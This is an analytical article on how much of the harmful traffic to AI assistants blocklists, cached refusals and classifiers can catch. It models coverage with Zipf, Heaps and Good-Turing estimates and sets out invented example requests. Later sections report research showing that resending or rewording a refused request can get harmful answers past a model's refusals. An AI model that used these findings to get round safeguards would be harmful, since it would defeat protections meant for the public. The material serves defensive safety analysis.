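# How far blocklists and cached refusals can cover harmful requests to AI systems

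## Stored refusals, blocklists and learned refusals

A blocklist is a stored list of requests, words or patterns. A request is the text a user sends, which people who study search engines call a query. When a request matches an entry on the list, the service refuses it. Companies that offer large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sell blocklists to their business customers alongside safeguards that work without any list. These include input classifiers, which are separate models trained to score each request for harm, and learned refusal, in which the assistant turns down some requests because of its own training.

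Checking text against a list takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It also lets an operator react quickly. On Microsoft's system, for example, the company says a new entry takes effect in about five minutes. But a list contains only what somebody has put on it. How much this limits coverage depends on how often people ask for the same harmful thing and how much their wording varies.

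### One request and six safeguards

Suppose a user types, "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" Two one-word changes help to tell the safeguards apart. Changing "front" to "back" leaves the request just as bad, but changing "neighbour's" to "own" makes it a request from somebody who is locked out, so refusing it would be a false refusal (the refusal of a harmless request). Imagine also that the service runs six safeguards in a row, starting with pure lookup. Real services use some of them, in various orders.

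The strictest method is an exact blocklist. The operator stores the whole sentence, and the service compares incoming text with it character by character, perhaps after changing capitals to lowercase. The front-door request matches, so the user gets a refusal and the model never runs. The back-door version passes because it differs by a word, and the front-door request would also pass if the user spelled "neighbour" as "neighbor". The locked-out householder's request passes too, as it should.

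A cached refusal relies on the same comparison, but nobody has to write the list. The first time the front-door request arrives, the store is empty, so the request goes to the model, which declines it. The service saves the text together with the refusal, and the next person to send that sentence gets the saved refusal. Someone who asks about the back door gets a fresh decision from the model, and if the model declines again, the service adds another entry. Unless staff add entries by hand, the store contains only requests that the model has already refused.

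A word or pattern list stores fragments, and a fragment can match anywhere in the text. The fragment "without a key" would stop both the front-door and the back-door request, but also the householder and a music student who wants to write a tune without a key signature. How much a fragment blocks also depends on whether it must match whole words. Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant*, a manual page for the workplace assistant Gemini Enterprise, describes two matching rules that customers can choose between. A ban on "Hello" also rejects "Helloworld" under a simple string match, but not under a word-boundary match. A simple string match on "without a key" would therefore block questions about using a laptop without a keyboard.

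An operator can do better with a regular expression (regex), a pattern that describes a set of strings. A regex that requires "neighbour" or "neighbor", then "door", then "without a key" would block the requests about the front and back doors and allow the householder's, but it would miss a request that used "with no key" instead.

Rewording of that kind is the problem a semantic cache addresses. Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *MeanCache*, give a harmless example: one user asks how to increase a smartphone's battery life, another wants tips for extending the duration of a phone's power source. Caches that match keywords miss the connection. A semantic cache returns an earlier answer when a new request is close enough in meaning to a stored one. To measure closeness, a model first converts each request into an embedding, a long row of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings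 get similar rows. The usual yardstick is the cosine similarity of two embeddings E1 and E2:

similarity = (E1 · E2) / (‖E1‖ × ‖E2‖)

The numerator multiplies the two rows entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two rows. The result ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning that the rows point in the same direction. For example, the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

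Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, describe how a semantic cache works. The cache finds the stored request nearest to the new one. In the simplest designs, it returns the stored answer if the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, which engineers call a hit. If there is no hit, the lookup is a miss, so the request goes to the model and the cache may keep it as a new entry. If the stored answer to the front-door request is a refusal, the back-door request will probably receive it too. The householder's request is harder to handle because it shares ten of its eleven words with the stored one, so its embedding may lie very near, but she needs a different answer. Cui and colleagues point out that every hit carries a risk of error.

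Microsoft sells a semantic cache as part of Azure API Management, its gateway for traffic to AI models. The cache scores matches from 0 to 1, with smaller numbers for closer matches, and Microsoft suggests starting with a low threshold such as 0.05. It is meant to save bandwidth, processing and waiting time. A refusal written by the model would presumably be stored like any other answer, but the sample configuration keeps a separate cache for each subscription, so a refusal stored for one subscriber would not be reused when another sends the same request. Gill and colleagues go further and keep the cache on the user's own device for privacy, where the user can skip the stored answer and force a new one. This design is sensible for saving money but close to useless for stopping misuse.

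In a conversation, a follow-up such as "And without a key?" means little by itself, so Gill and colleagues store the chain of earlier messages with each request and compare the chains as well.

Engineers train an input classifier on examples of harmful and harmless text, and it stores the result as numerical weights, not as a list of requests. The classifier computes a score for any text, including text that nobody has sent before, and the service blocks whatever scores above a chosen level. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building on AI models, classifiers scan both the user's request and the model's output for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, and customers choose the severity at which blocking starts. Changing "front" to "back" in a request should barely affect the score, but changing "neighbour's" to "own" should affect it a good deal, though only if the training examples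 taught the difference.

The door request does not fit any of those four categories well, so a customer worried about burglary would want a separate category. Microsoft offers several tools for that, ranging from simple lookup to generalisation, which means correctly handling requests that differ from every stored or training example. A blocklist matches only exact text. A "rapid" custom category searches by embedding and adds a lightweight classifier. A "standard" custom category trains a new model on 50 to 5,000 examples of the unwanted content, after an LLM has expanded the set, and the training can take several hours. On Bedrock, Amazon's rival platform, a customer can define "denied topics". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* lists a limit of 30 denied topics per guardrail (a bundle of safety settings), each with up to five example phrases.

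Learned refusal, at the far end of the scale, comes from training. Developers train the model on many requests paired with the kind of response they want, including refusals, and the tendency to refuse ends up in the same weights that produce its answers. The model writes a refusal as it writes any other reply, without looking anything up, and the earlier conversation can affect whether it refuses. A well-trained model declines to help with either of the neighbour's doors and tells the householder to ring a locksmith, though it can get any of these requests wrong. Because models usually choose their words with some randomness, the same request can also get a refusal one time and an answer another. A stored refusal doesn't vary in this way, so consistency is one thing it can add to a model that already refuses most of the time.

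### Blocklists as commercial products

The lists on sale today are mostly word and pattern lists. Their limits are modest.

| Product | Entries | Longest entry | Kinds of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock word filter | 10,000 per list | three words, 100 characters per word | exact word or phrase |
| Azure OpenAI blocklist (Microsoft Foundry) | 10,000 per list | 1,000 characters | exact text or regex |
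| Azure AI Content Safety blocklist (Microsoft) | 10,000 across all lists | 128 characters | exact text |
| Gemini Enterprise banned phrases (Google) | none stated | none stated | substring or whole word |

AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes Amazon Bedrock's word filter. The filter checks both requests and the model's responses, and customers can set it to block matches or only report them. It holds at most 10,000 entries, and AWS does not raise this limit on request. Bedrock customers can also write up to 30 regexes in most regions, each at most 500 characters long, but only in a separate filter for sensitive information.

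An "exact match" means that the entry appears as written somewhere in the message, even if the message contains other text. In the sample code for Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft adds the single word "bleed" to a blocklist and tests it on a longer threatening sentence. In the company's demonstration for Azure OpenAI, a blocklist named "pizza" blocks a request, and the service returns an error asking the user to modify the prompt and retry. This advice is as useful to someone trying to get around the filter as it is to someone who triggered it by accident.

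Customers could only partly turn these products into exact blocklists by loading whole harmful requests into them. The front-door request has 54 characters and fits both Microsoft lists, although the service would still look for it inside longer messages. Amazon's filter would not accept the request because it has eleven words. A Bedrock customer would have to enter a piece of three words or fewer, such as "without a key", which would also block harmless messages from householders and musicians. Ten thousand entries can cover many requests if they are single words, since one word can match thousands of different requests, but far fewer if they are complete sentences, which match little besides themselves.

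Vendors do not market blocklists as a main line of defence. Microsoft tells customers that its default classifiers suffice for most content moderation and that blocklists are for terms specific to their own use. AWS suggests using them for profanity, offensive content and the names of competitors or products. Both companies supply a ready-made profanity list. In Foundry, blocklists are still a preview feature, and Microsoft supports them only for Azure OpenAI models. Blocklists can also reduce processing, because Azure AI Content Safety customers can have the analysis stop at the first match, before the classifiers report anything. This may be useful because Microsoft estimates that guardrail processing in Foundry adds 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it runs.

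### Head and tail in a log of twenty requests

A store of whole requests is useful only if the same requests recur. Search companies have long cached result pages because a small set of queries recurs, as Cui and colleagues note. A store's reach depends on how small the recurring set is and how much of the traffic lies outside it.

The invented log below is short enough to count by hand. It contains twenty requests in eleven different wordings, and a cautious operator would want to refuse all of them.

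| Request | Times sent |
|---|---|
| How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key? | 6 |
| How do I read my partner's messages in secret? | 4 |
| Write me a fake doctor's note for work | 2 |
| How do I open my neighbour's back door without a key? | 1 |
| Way to get in next door with no key | 1 |
| See what my partner is texting without them noticing | 1 |
| Review a restaurant I have never been to | 1 |
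| Make a used car's mileage look lower | 1 |
| Draft an email that looks as if my bank sent it | 1 |
| Get a refund for a concert I did attend | 1 |
| Write a reference from a boss I never had | 1 |

The frequent requests at the top of the log form its head, and the rare ones form its tail, with no official line between them. A request that occurs exactly once is a singleton. This log has eight singletons, which account for eight of the eleven wordings and eight of the twenty requests, or 40% of the traffic. A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few requests are very frequent but the many rare ones still add up to a large share, as they do here. In a light-tailed log, an operator could ignore the rare requests because they would add up to almost nothing.

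Coverage is the share of arriving requests that match an entry in the store. A list with only the front-door request covers six of the twenty, or 30%. Adding the second row brings coverage to 50%, and the third to 60%. After that, each new entry adds only one request, or 5% of this log. Even that overstates the benefit, because an entry copied from today's log helps tomorrow only if somebody sends the same words again, and a request that appeared once may never return.

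Cached refusals do worse than a list written in advance, because the cache can't match a wording until it has already appeared once. The 20 requests use eleven wordings, so eleven requests are misses and the other nine are hits, for a coverage of 45%.

The size of the tail also depends on what counts as the same request. Two of the singletons are rewordings of the question about the neighbour's door, and one is a rewording of the question about the partner's messages. With a semantic cache that matched all three and made no mistakes, there would be eight different requests instead of the eleven under exact comparison. Starting empty, the cache would miss eight times, for a hit rate of 60%.

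All these percentages give a forged doctor's note and a forged bank email equal weight, though few people would consider them equally harmful. Severity-weighted coverage weights each request in proportion to the harm that answering it would do. Suppose the bank email, which could empty somebody's account, has a weight of ten and every other request has a weight of one. The log then has a total weight of 29, of which the three-entry list still covers 12, so its coverage falls from 60% to 41%.

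Coverage has a deeper fault as a measure of safety, because it counts requests that the model would have refused anyway. If the model on its own would have refused eleven of the twelve requests that the three-entry list matches, the list has prevented one harmful answer in twenty requests. An operator therefore needs to know what share of misuse a store can prevent beyond what the model would refuse on its own. For cached refusals copied from the model's own decisions, that share could be close to zero, except where the model would have answered on a second try.

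## The share of requests a finite list can match

In the invented log, three entries covered 60% of the twenty requests. A real service receives millions, and nobody can list everything its users might send. To estimate what a list of a given size would cover, an operator has to assume something about how quickly requests become rarer from the head to the tail. The calculations below treat each entry as a whole request, so they do not apply to word lists.

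### From Zipf's law to a coverage formula

If the possible harmful requests are ranked by how often people send them, with the most frequent at rank 1, then under Zipf's law the request of rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r^s. The exponent s sets how steeply frequency falls. With s = 1, the second request is half as frequent as the first and the tenth is a tenth as frequent. In *Web Usage Mining in Search Engines*, Baeza-Yates traces the law to the late 1940s, when it described the populations of cities and the frequencies of English words.

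Suppose that users can send M different requests, and write S(n) for the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … + 1/n^s. The probabilities of all M requests must add up to 1, so the request of rank r has the probability

p(r) = (1/r^s) / S(M)

A list of the N most frequent requests matches the next arrival with probability p(1) + p(2) + … + p(N), which gives

coverage = S(N) / S(M)

If requests arrive independently, a list of the N most frequent requests matches at least as large a share as any other list of N entries, as *Impact of traffic mix on caching performance in a content-centric network* (2012) notes for caches. The formula therefore gives the best case for the operator, who in practice has to guess which requests are most frequent.

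Amazon and Microsoft allow lists of 10,000 entries. If there are a billion possible requests and s = 1, a list of that length covers 46% of the traffic, because S(10,000) is 9.79 and S(1,000,000,000) is 21.30. Coverage drops to 9% for s = 0.8, where the sums are 27.1 and 311, and rises to 87% for s = 1.2, where they are 4.80 and 5.51. The table also shows the coverage of a list of a million entries, the number of entries needed to cover half the traffic, and the coverage of the 10,000-entry list if there are a trillion possible requests.

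| Exponent s | 10,000 entries | 1,000,000 entries | Entries needed for 50% | 10,000 entries, a trillion possible requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9% | 24% | about 34 million | 2% |
| 1.0 | 46% | 68% | about 24,000 | 35% |
| 1.2 | 87% | 96% | 17 | 86% |

A small change in the exponent has such a large effect because the ranks span many powers of ten. They can be divided into bands that each end at a rank ten times higher than the last (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on). Each band contains ten times as many requests as the one before, and each of those requests is 10^s times rarer. If s = 1, the two effects cancel and every band carries about the same traffic. A billion requests make nine bands, and a list of 10,000 covers four of them, or 44%, which is close to the 46% in the table. If s = 0.8, each band carries about 1.6 times as much traffic as the one before, and the last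 band, from rank 100 million to rank one billion, accounts for 37% of all traffic. If s = 1.2, each band carries only about 0.6 times as much as the one before, so the rarest requests add little to the total.

The exponent also decides whether the operator needs to know M, which for sentences in ordinary language is anybody's guess. Above 1, it hardly matters. Below 1, coverage depends on the fraction of all possible requests that the list contains, as *Exploring the Memory-Bandwidth Tradeoff in an Information-Centric Network* (2013) points out, so a list has to grow in proportion to M just to keep its coverage. For exponents other than 1, readers who want to try their own values can avoid the long sums with an approximation that *Server Memory*, a page from the computing association USENIX, applies to web servers:

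coverage ≈ (1 − N^(1−s)) / (1 − M^(1−s))

For the list of 10,000 it gives just under 9% at s = 0.8 and just under 86% at s = 1.2.

The classic test of how well the formula describes real traffic used web pages. *Web Caching and Zipf-like Distributions* (Breslau, Cao and colleagues, 1999) studied records from web proxies, the shared machines through which an organisation's users fetch pages. Page popularity was only "Zipf-like", with an exponent that varied between records, but a model with independent requests still reproduced the way hit rates grew. An earlier account of the same work, *Finite Cache, Infinite Request Stream*, reports that hit rates in traffic from Boston University, Virginia Tech and Digital Equipment Corporation rose with the logarithm of the cache's size, as the formula implies for s = 1. The model predicts the growth of the hit rate better than its level, partly because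 web pages change and a cache has to fetch them again.

A single exponent also may not fit the whole popularity curve. In *Exploring the Memory-Bandwidth Tradeoff*, the curve for internet content has three stretches with different slopes, and assuming s = 0.8 throughout gives wrong hit rates for both small and large caches. An operator who measures the slope for the most common requests and extends it to the rare ones could make the same mistake.

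*Improved Techniques for Result Caching in Web Search Engines* (Gan and Suel, 2009) reports a measured exponent of 0.82 for searches and cites others between 0.59 and 0.86. Exponents in this range would put a list of requests closer to the first row of the table than to the other two. These figures don't show whether harmful requests to chat assistants have a similar exponent.

### The ceiling on exact matching

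Suppose now that storage costs nothing and the operator keeps every harmful request that arrives. An exact-match store still misses the first occurrence of each request, as the cached refusals did in the invented log. If n requests include D different ones, a store that starts empty can match at most n − D of them, so

ceiling = 1 − D/n

For the invented log, this gives 45%, the same as the count by hand. A list written in advance can exceed the ceiling only if a staff member thinks of a wording before a user sends it.

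The ceiling rises as the store fills, though slowly. Cao (1998), in *Infinite Cache, Finite Request Stream*, works out the chance that the next request is already in the store after R arrivals:

H(R) = the sum, over all ranks r, of p(r) × (1 − (1 − p(r))^R)

Here (1 − p(r))^R is the chance that none of the R arrivals was request r, so the bracketed term is the chance that the store contains r. With s = 1 and a billion possible requests, the hit rate is about 56% after a million arrivals, 67% after ten million and 78% after a hundred million. Each tenfold increase in arrivals adds about eleven percentage points, even with unlimited storage.

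*A Refreshing Perspective of Search Engine Caching* (Cambazoglu, Junqueira and colleagues, 2010) reports that a group of Yahoo's search servers received 130.3 million requests over nine days, of which 65.1 million were distinct. A cache that was empty on the first day could therefore match at most 50% of the requests. In the paper's simulations, an unlimited cache reached hit rates of up to 60%. The two figures are compatible because the 50% is an average over the whole period, including the first hours, when the cache was almost empty.

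However large a cache is, it misses each distinct request the first time it appears. In Yahoo's log, that includes 49.7 million requests that appeared only once (singletons) and another 15.4 million that appeared more than once. Cambazoglu and colleagues write that only singletons miss a large enough cache, which understates the misses by leaving out the first appearance of each repeated request.

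### Estimating how many requests will be new

An operator can estimate the hit rate of a store without knowing either s or M. The method comes from Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, who wrote mainly about animals of different species but had vocabulary and chess in mind as well. He credits the central formula to the mathematician Alan Turing, so statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate:

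chance that the next request is new ≈ n1 / n

where n1 is the number of singletons and n is the number of requests seen so far.

The last request in the log was new on arrival only if it is a singleton, meaning that no other copy of it appears in the log. When the order of arrival carries no information, every request in the log is equally likely to have come last, so the share of requests that are singletons estimates the share of arrivals that are new.

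The invented log has eight singletons among twenty requests, so the chance that the twenty-first is new is about 8/20 = 40%. A store of all eleven wordings should therefore match it about 60% of the time. Eight singletons are far too few for a reliable figure, and Good warns that the method works better when there are many. Yahoo's log has plenty of singletons, and the estimate there is 49.7/130.3 = 38% new requests. That implies a hit rate of 62%, close to the highest rate Cambazoglu and colleagues observed, 60%.

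The estimate assumes that the log is a random sample and that later requests come from the same population. Under these assumptions, it also applies to a list that the operator copies from the log and never updates. About 38% of Yahoo's later requests would not be on the list, and that share would stay constant over time. If the operator keeps adding entries, the share falls, and predicting how fast requires a second law.

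### How the number of different requests grows

Heaps' law describes how many different items appear as a collection grows. Linguists use it for the number of different words in a text, and *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives it in a form that carries over to requests:

D ≈ K × n^β

where K is a positive constant and β lies between 0 and 1. Since β is below 1, doubling the traffic less than doubles the number of different requests.

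If K = 4 and β = 0.75, for example, the first 10,000 requests contain 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 different ones, and the first 100 million contain 4 × 1,000,000 = 4 million. The ceiling on exact matching rises from 60% to 96%. The chance that the next request is new is the slope of the curve, β × D/n, which falls from 30% to 3% as traffic grows ten-thousandfold.

If the slope β × D/n equals the Good-Turing estimate n1/n, then β is the share of different requests that appear only once. In Yahoo's log this is 49.7/65.1, or about 0.76. A log ten times as long would then have about 377 million different requests, and 22% of incoming requests would still be new. This extrapolates from a single log, but it suggests that new requests can remain common even as a log grows. For comparison, Baeza-Yates puts β at around 0.5 for words in English text and 0.6 for words on the web. The number of different requests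 should grow faster than the number of different words because people can keep combining the same words into new requests.

Researchers disagree about whether Heaps' law strictly follows from Zipf's law. Lü, Zhang and Zhou (2010), in *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law*, treat Heaps' law as a consequence of Zipf's. According to *A scaling law beyond Zipf's law and its relation to Heaps' law* (2013), several derivations give β = 1/s for very large systems, so s = 1.25 would correspond to β = 0.8. The relation cannot hold for s below 1, because β cannot exceed 1. In that case, the number of different requests grows almost in proportion to traffic until the log is large compared with M. Lü and colleagues find that β also depends on the size of the system when the system is finite. *Log-log Convexity of Type-Token Growth in Zipf's Systems* (2014) argues that random systems which obey a carefully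 defined version of Zipf's law violate Heaps' law.

For an operator, the dispute mostly limits how far ahead projections can be trusted. *Complex systems approach to natural language* says that Heaps' law typically holds over a few orders of magnitude, after which vocabulary grows more slowly as a text uses up the available words. Possible sentences are much harder to exhaust, so the growth in distinct requests may slow later than the growth in vocabulary. Still, a projection to ten times the present traffic is safer than the worked example's projection to ten thousand times.

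### Coverage of yesterday's log and of tomorrow's requests

A list copied from a log will nearly always match a larger share of that log than of later traffic. The operator chose the entries for their high counts, and some counts were high by luck that does not carry over to the next day. In the extreme case, a list of every request in the log matches 100% of it, however many of those requests appeared only once.

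Good's chess example shows the size of the effect. He took 385 games published in the *British Chess Magazine* in 1951 and counted two openings as the same only if their first six moves were the same, in the same order, a rule as strict as an exact blocklist. The games contained 174 different openings, 126 of which occurred once. Good then estimated how many future games a player would recognise after learning some or all of these openings. The third column below is calculated from his counts, and the last column gives his estimates.

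| Openings learned | Number | Share of the 385 games | Expected share of future games |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 174 | 100% | 67% |
| Those seen at least twice | 48 | 67% | 55% |
| Those seen at least three times | 26 | 56% | 49% |

The expected share in each row is almost the same as the share of past games in the row below, which follows from Good's formulas. A list of every request seen at least twice will therefore cover about the same share of future traffic as requests seen at least three times made up of past traffic. The same rule applies at higher counts.

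The table also shows that openings seen only once add little coverage. The 48 openings seen at least twice account for 55% of future games, or more than one percentage point each. The other 126 add only twelve points, or about a tenth of a point each. Many of these are rare openings that happened to turn up in 1951, and the player may never meet them again.

Dividing an item's count by the size of the log overstates how common such items are. The results can be "wildly inaccurate", in the words of Gale and Sampson, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*. Good replaces the count r with a corrected count

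r* = (r + 1) × n(r+1) / n(r)

where n(r) is the number of items seen exactly r times. He first smooths these numbers to remove accidental bumps. For an opening seen once, r* comes to 0.39, so its expected frequency is 0.39/385 and not 1/385.

Gan and Suel explain the same point with a lottery in which a few people buy many tickets every week and a great many buy one or two. Someone who wins once may well be a small buyer, since there are so many of them, but someone who wins twice is probably a big buyer and can be expected to hold more than twice as many tickets as a typical single winner. Similarly, a request that appears once might be a typing error or an odd combination of words, and a second appearance is much stronger evidence that it belongs on the list.

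When every entry has equal value, the correction does not change which entries an operator should keep, because a request seen twice still ranks above a request seen once. Gan and Suel point out that the choice can change when entries have different weights. They were considering the computation needed to process a search, but the weight could equally be the harm an answer would do. Suppose a request seen once has a weight of nine and another seen twice has a weight of four. Multiplying each weight by the raw count gives the first request a score of 9 and the second a score of 8. With the corrected counts from Good's chess data, which are 0.39 and about 1, the scores are about 3.5 and 4, so the operator should keep the second request instead.

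A wasted entry on a list limited to 10,000 entries takes the place of another, whereas in a store with no size limit it does little harm beyond taking up space. An operator who fills the list from a small log will soon run out of requests that appear in it more than once and start adding ones that appear only once.

A list's future coverage can be estimated by building the list from one period's requests and testing it on the next period's. Gan and Suel do this with an AOL search log, using the first 15 million requests to fill several kinds of cache and the last 2.7 million to measure hit rates. Baeza-Yates reports that for TodoCL, a Chilean search engine, 2,000 stored answers cover 20% of requests and around 100,000 cover 50%. He appears to have measured this coverage on the same log from which he chose the entries. That log has 777,351 requests, so the later entries can't have occurred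 more than a few times each, and coverage of future requests would probably be lower.

### When requests come in bursts and users adapt

All of these estimates assume that requests arrive independently from a distribution that does not change, and that the store recognises only identical text. Cao (1998), in *The Model*, calls this an artificial model and uses it to find out how much such simple assumptions can explain, which for web pages was a good deal. But refusing a request can change what people send, which would violate the assumption of a fixed distribution.

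Even without refusals, repeats tend to cluster in time. More than half of the repeats in Yahoo's log came within an hour of the previous occurrence. Gan and Suel found that when a request occurred exactly twice in the AOL log, the second occurrence mostly followed within minutes or at most an hour, usually from the same user. In *Temporal Locality in Web Request Streams*, Jin and Bestavros (1999) distinguish repeats caused by an item's popularity from repeats that occur because one request makes another likely soon afterwards.

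A cached refusal is available seconds after the first attempt, in time for a user who resends the same text. A list that staff compile overnight comes too late for that user, and the new entry adds little if nobody else uses those words. Such quick repeats also make the Good-Turing estimate too optimistic. If someone sends an unusual request twice in five minutes, it doesn't count as a singleton, even though it is no more likely to return next week than if they had sent it once.

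Loosening the match would change the distribution, because merging several wordings into one request lowers M and enlarges the head. The formulas would still apply, but an operator would have to measure the exponent and count the singletons again under the new rule.

Users who adapt are a bigger problem for the estimates. A harmful request may well become less common once it is on a blocklist, because a user who gets a refusal can reword it, whereas caching a web page does not make it less popular. The most frequent entries then lose the most traffic. In the example with s = 1 and a billion possible requests, the top ten requests carry 14% of the traffic. If everybody who sent one of those ten switched to a wording of their own, the coverage of a 10,000-entry list would fall from 46% to 32%. Adding the new wordings to the list would not restore the coverage, because each would appear only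 once.

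## From matched requests to prevented misuse

An operator who knew a list's exact coverage would still not know how much misuse it prevents. A match prevents harm only if the answer would have caused harm, the system would have given that answer without the list, and the user does not then get it another way.

### Four factors

For each stored request, let f be its share of all harmful requests and h its severity. Let a be the chance that the system would answer it without the list, and w the chance that a blocked user gets the answer another way. Then

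misuse prevented = the sum, over all stored requests, of f × h × a × (1 − w)

In the log of twenty invented requests, the question about the neighbour's front door made up 30% of the traffic. Suppose its severity is 1, the model answers it one time in ten, and half of the blocked users find another way. Storing the question then prevents 0.30 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015 units of harm per request, or 1.5 units per 100 requests, although it covers 30 of those requests.

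Adding up f alone gives coverage. Adding up f × h, and dividing by the same sum over all harmful requests, gives severity-weighted coverage. Severity is hard to measure because the harm depends on the answer as well as the request. *SciHazard* (2026), a set of tests on dangerous scientific questions, rates the severity of each request from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. An answer is rated from 1 to 4 for how usable it is and from 1 to 4 for how much new risk it adds, and its score is the severity multiplied by the sum of these two ratings, divided by 8. For a question of severity 5, a fully usable answer with the lowest rating for new risk scores 5 × (4 + 1)/8, or about 3.1. *FUSE* (2026) also gives more weight to answers that go beyond public documents, and its "expected harm" counts refusals and empty replies as zero. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses four levels that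 combine how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. These scores cover severity and the model's own refusals, so an operator would need other data for frequency and rewording.

An operator has to measure *a* with every other safeguard switched on, because a classifier or the model's training may already stop the request. The last factor, *w*, accounts for users who reword the request or turn to a rival assistant or a search engine. If the severity scale already discounts publicly available information, *w* should leave out search engines to avoid counting them twice.

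### Half the requests and 4% of the harm

The figures below are invented. They describe a service whose model reliably refuses common harmful requests but is less reliable at refusing rare ones, which are the most dangerous.

| Group | Share of harmful requests | Severity | Refused without the list | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 50% | 1 | 98% | 0.50 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.010 |
| Middle | 30% | 1 | 90% | 0.30 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
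| Tail | 20% | 5 | 80% | 0.20 × 5 × 0.20 = 0.200 |
| All | 100% | | | 0.240 |

Of a million harmful requests, 500,000 belong to the head. The model already refuses 490,000 of these, so a list that covers the whole head prevents only 10,000 answers. The model still answers 30,000 requests from the middle and 40,000 from the tail, and each tail answer is five times as harmful as one from the head or middle. With that weighting, the harm left after the model's own refusals equals that of 240,000 head answers. The list matches half of the harmful requests but removes only about 4% of this harm (10,000/240,000), or 2% if half of the blocked users succeed by rewording.

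Severity-weighted coverage is 28% in this example, so an operator who corrected for severity but not for existing refusals would overstate the effect nearly sevenfold. Extending the list to the middle raises coverage to 80% and the harm removed to 17%. A list that matched only a tenth of the tail, or 2% of the traffic, would remove 8% of the harm, twice as much as the list that covers the whole head. But tail requests seldom return in the same words, so that list would be the hardest to write.

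The calculation multiplies averages, which is valid only if, within each group, a request's severity is unrelated to the chance that the model answers it. If the few head requests that the model answers are the most harmful in the head, the list's true figure is higher than 4%.

### Assumptions that favour the list

The next table changes one or two of the example's assumptions at a time. The list covers the whole head in every row, so its coverage is 50% throughout.

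| Change to the example | Harm removed | If half of the blocked users reword |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% |
| Tail severity is 1 | 13% | 6% |
| Model refuses 90% in every group | 28% | 14% |
| Model refuses 90% in every group and tail severity is 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Model refuses only 50% of the head | 52% | 26% |
| Model refuses only 50% of the head and tail severity is 1 | 78% | 39% |

If severity and refusal rates are the same across all groups and nobody rewords their requests, the share of harm removed equals the share of requests covered. The list removes the same 28% of harm whether the model has no refusal training or refuses 90% of requests in every group, because only differences between groups affect the percentage. Without refusal training, though, the list would prevent fifty times as much harm as in the original example (0.5 units per request instead of 0.01).

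A list removes a larger share of the harm than the share of requests it covers only if the model answers the most common requests more readily than the rest, or if those requests are more harmful. This could happen when users find a request that gets past the model's training and share it word for word. Until the developers retrain the model, a new blocklist entry may be the best defence. The last row of the table also assumes that rare requests are no more harmful than common ones, which can be checked only against records of misuse.

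### Sending the same request again

A model with a 98% refusal rate on head requests might refuse each one 98 times out of 100, or it might always refuse 98 out of 100 requests and always answer the other two. A written blocklist works in both cases. Caching refusals doesn't help in the second case, because the model never refuses those two requests and so produces no refusal to cache.

For a model whose replies to the same request vary, let p be the chance of an answer on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one answer in k tries is

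1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, a user who sends the request 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one answer. The chance is 10% for ten repeats and 95% for 300. A cache that stores the first refusal cuts the 63% to 1%, because the user gets an answer only if the first try succeeds. But the cache only works for identical text, so a user who sends 100 different wordings, each with a 1% chance of success, still has a 63% chance of getting an answer.

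The cache also has to store only refusals. If it keeps whatever the model writes first, one time in 100 it will store a harmful answer and return it to everyone who sends the same text.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) treats repeats this way, as independent trials with a fixed chance of failure. In a first test on one model, that chance was about 5.5% at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1 (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). These figures are averages over many requests, so putting 7.6% into the formula does not show that ten repeats defeat any given refusal 55% of the time.

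The chance of getting a full answer seems to vary a great deal between requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests twenty times to each of four small models, varying the temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or full answer) on different tries. At least one try got a full answer for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, or 13%. Among those, the median expected number of tries to get one was only two. Some of the variation comes from the AI judges that labelled the replies. For the two models whose replies two judges had both labelled, the share of requests with mixed verdicts fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the labels on which the judges agreed.

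Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89% falling below the study's stability threshold, compared with none of the fifteen requests about self-harm. A stored refusal may therefore add most where the harm is mild or disputed. Requests with obvious danger words such as "bomb" got slightly more consistent verdicts than others, so a word list may add least for the requests it matches most easily.

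Much longer runs reveal rarer failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer, but 74.0% got at least one in 10,000 randomly sampled replies. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Hardly anyone would send a request 10,000 times, but 10,000 people might each send a popular one once. If the chance of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, the model will give them one on average, and a cache that stores the first refusal will almost certainly prevent it.

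Rewording a request can work much better than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, with no attempt at trickery, and found that the chance of a harmful answer could shift by several powers of ten. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02% to 45% with the most effective rewording. A stored refusal makes resending the same request pointless, so it might push a persistent user towards rewording, which can be more effective.

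Operators can also get consistent refusals without storing them. The method in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sends some requests to greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and returns the same refusal on every repeat. As temperature rises, the share of requests answered at least once in ten tries then grows far more slowly than under ordinary sampling.

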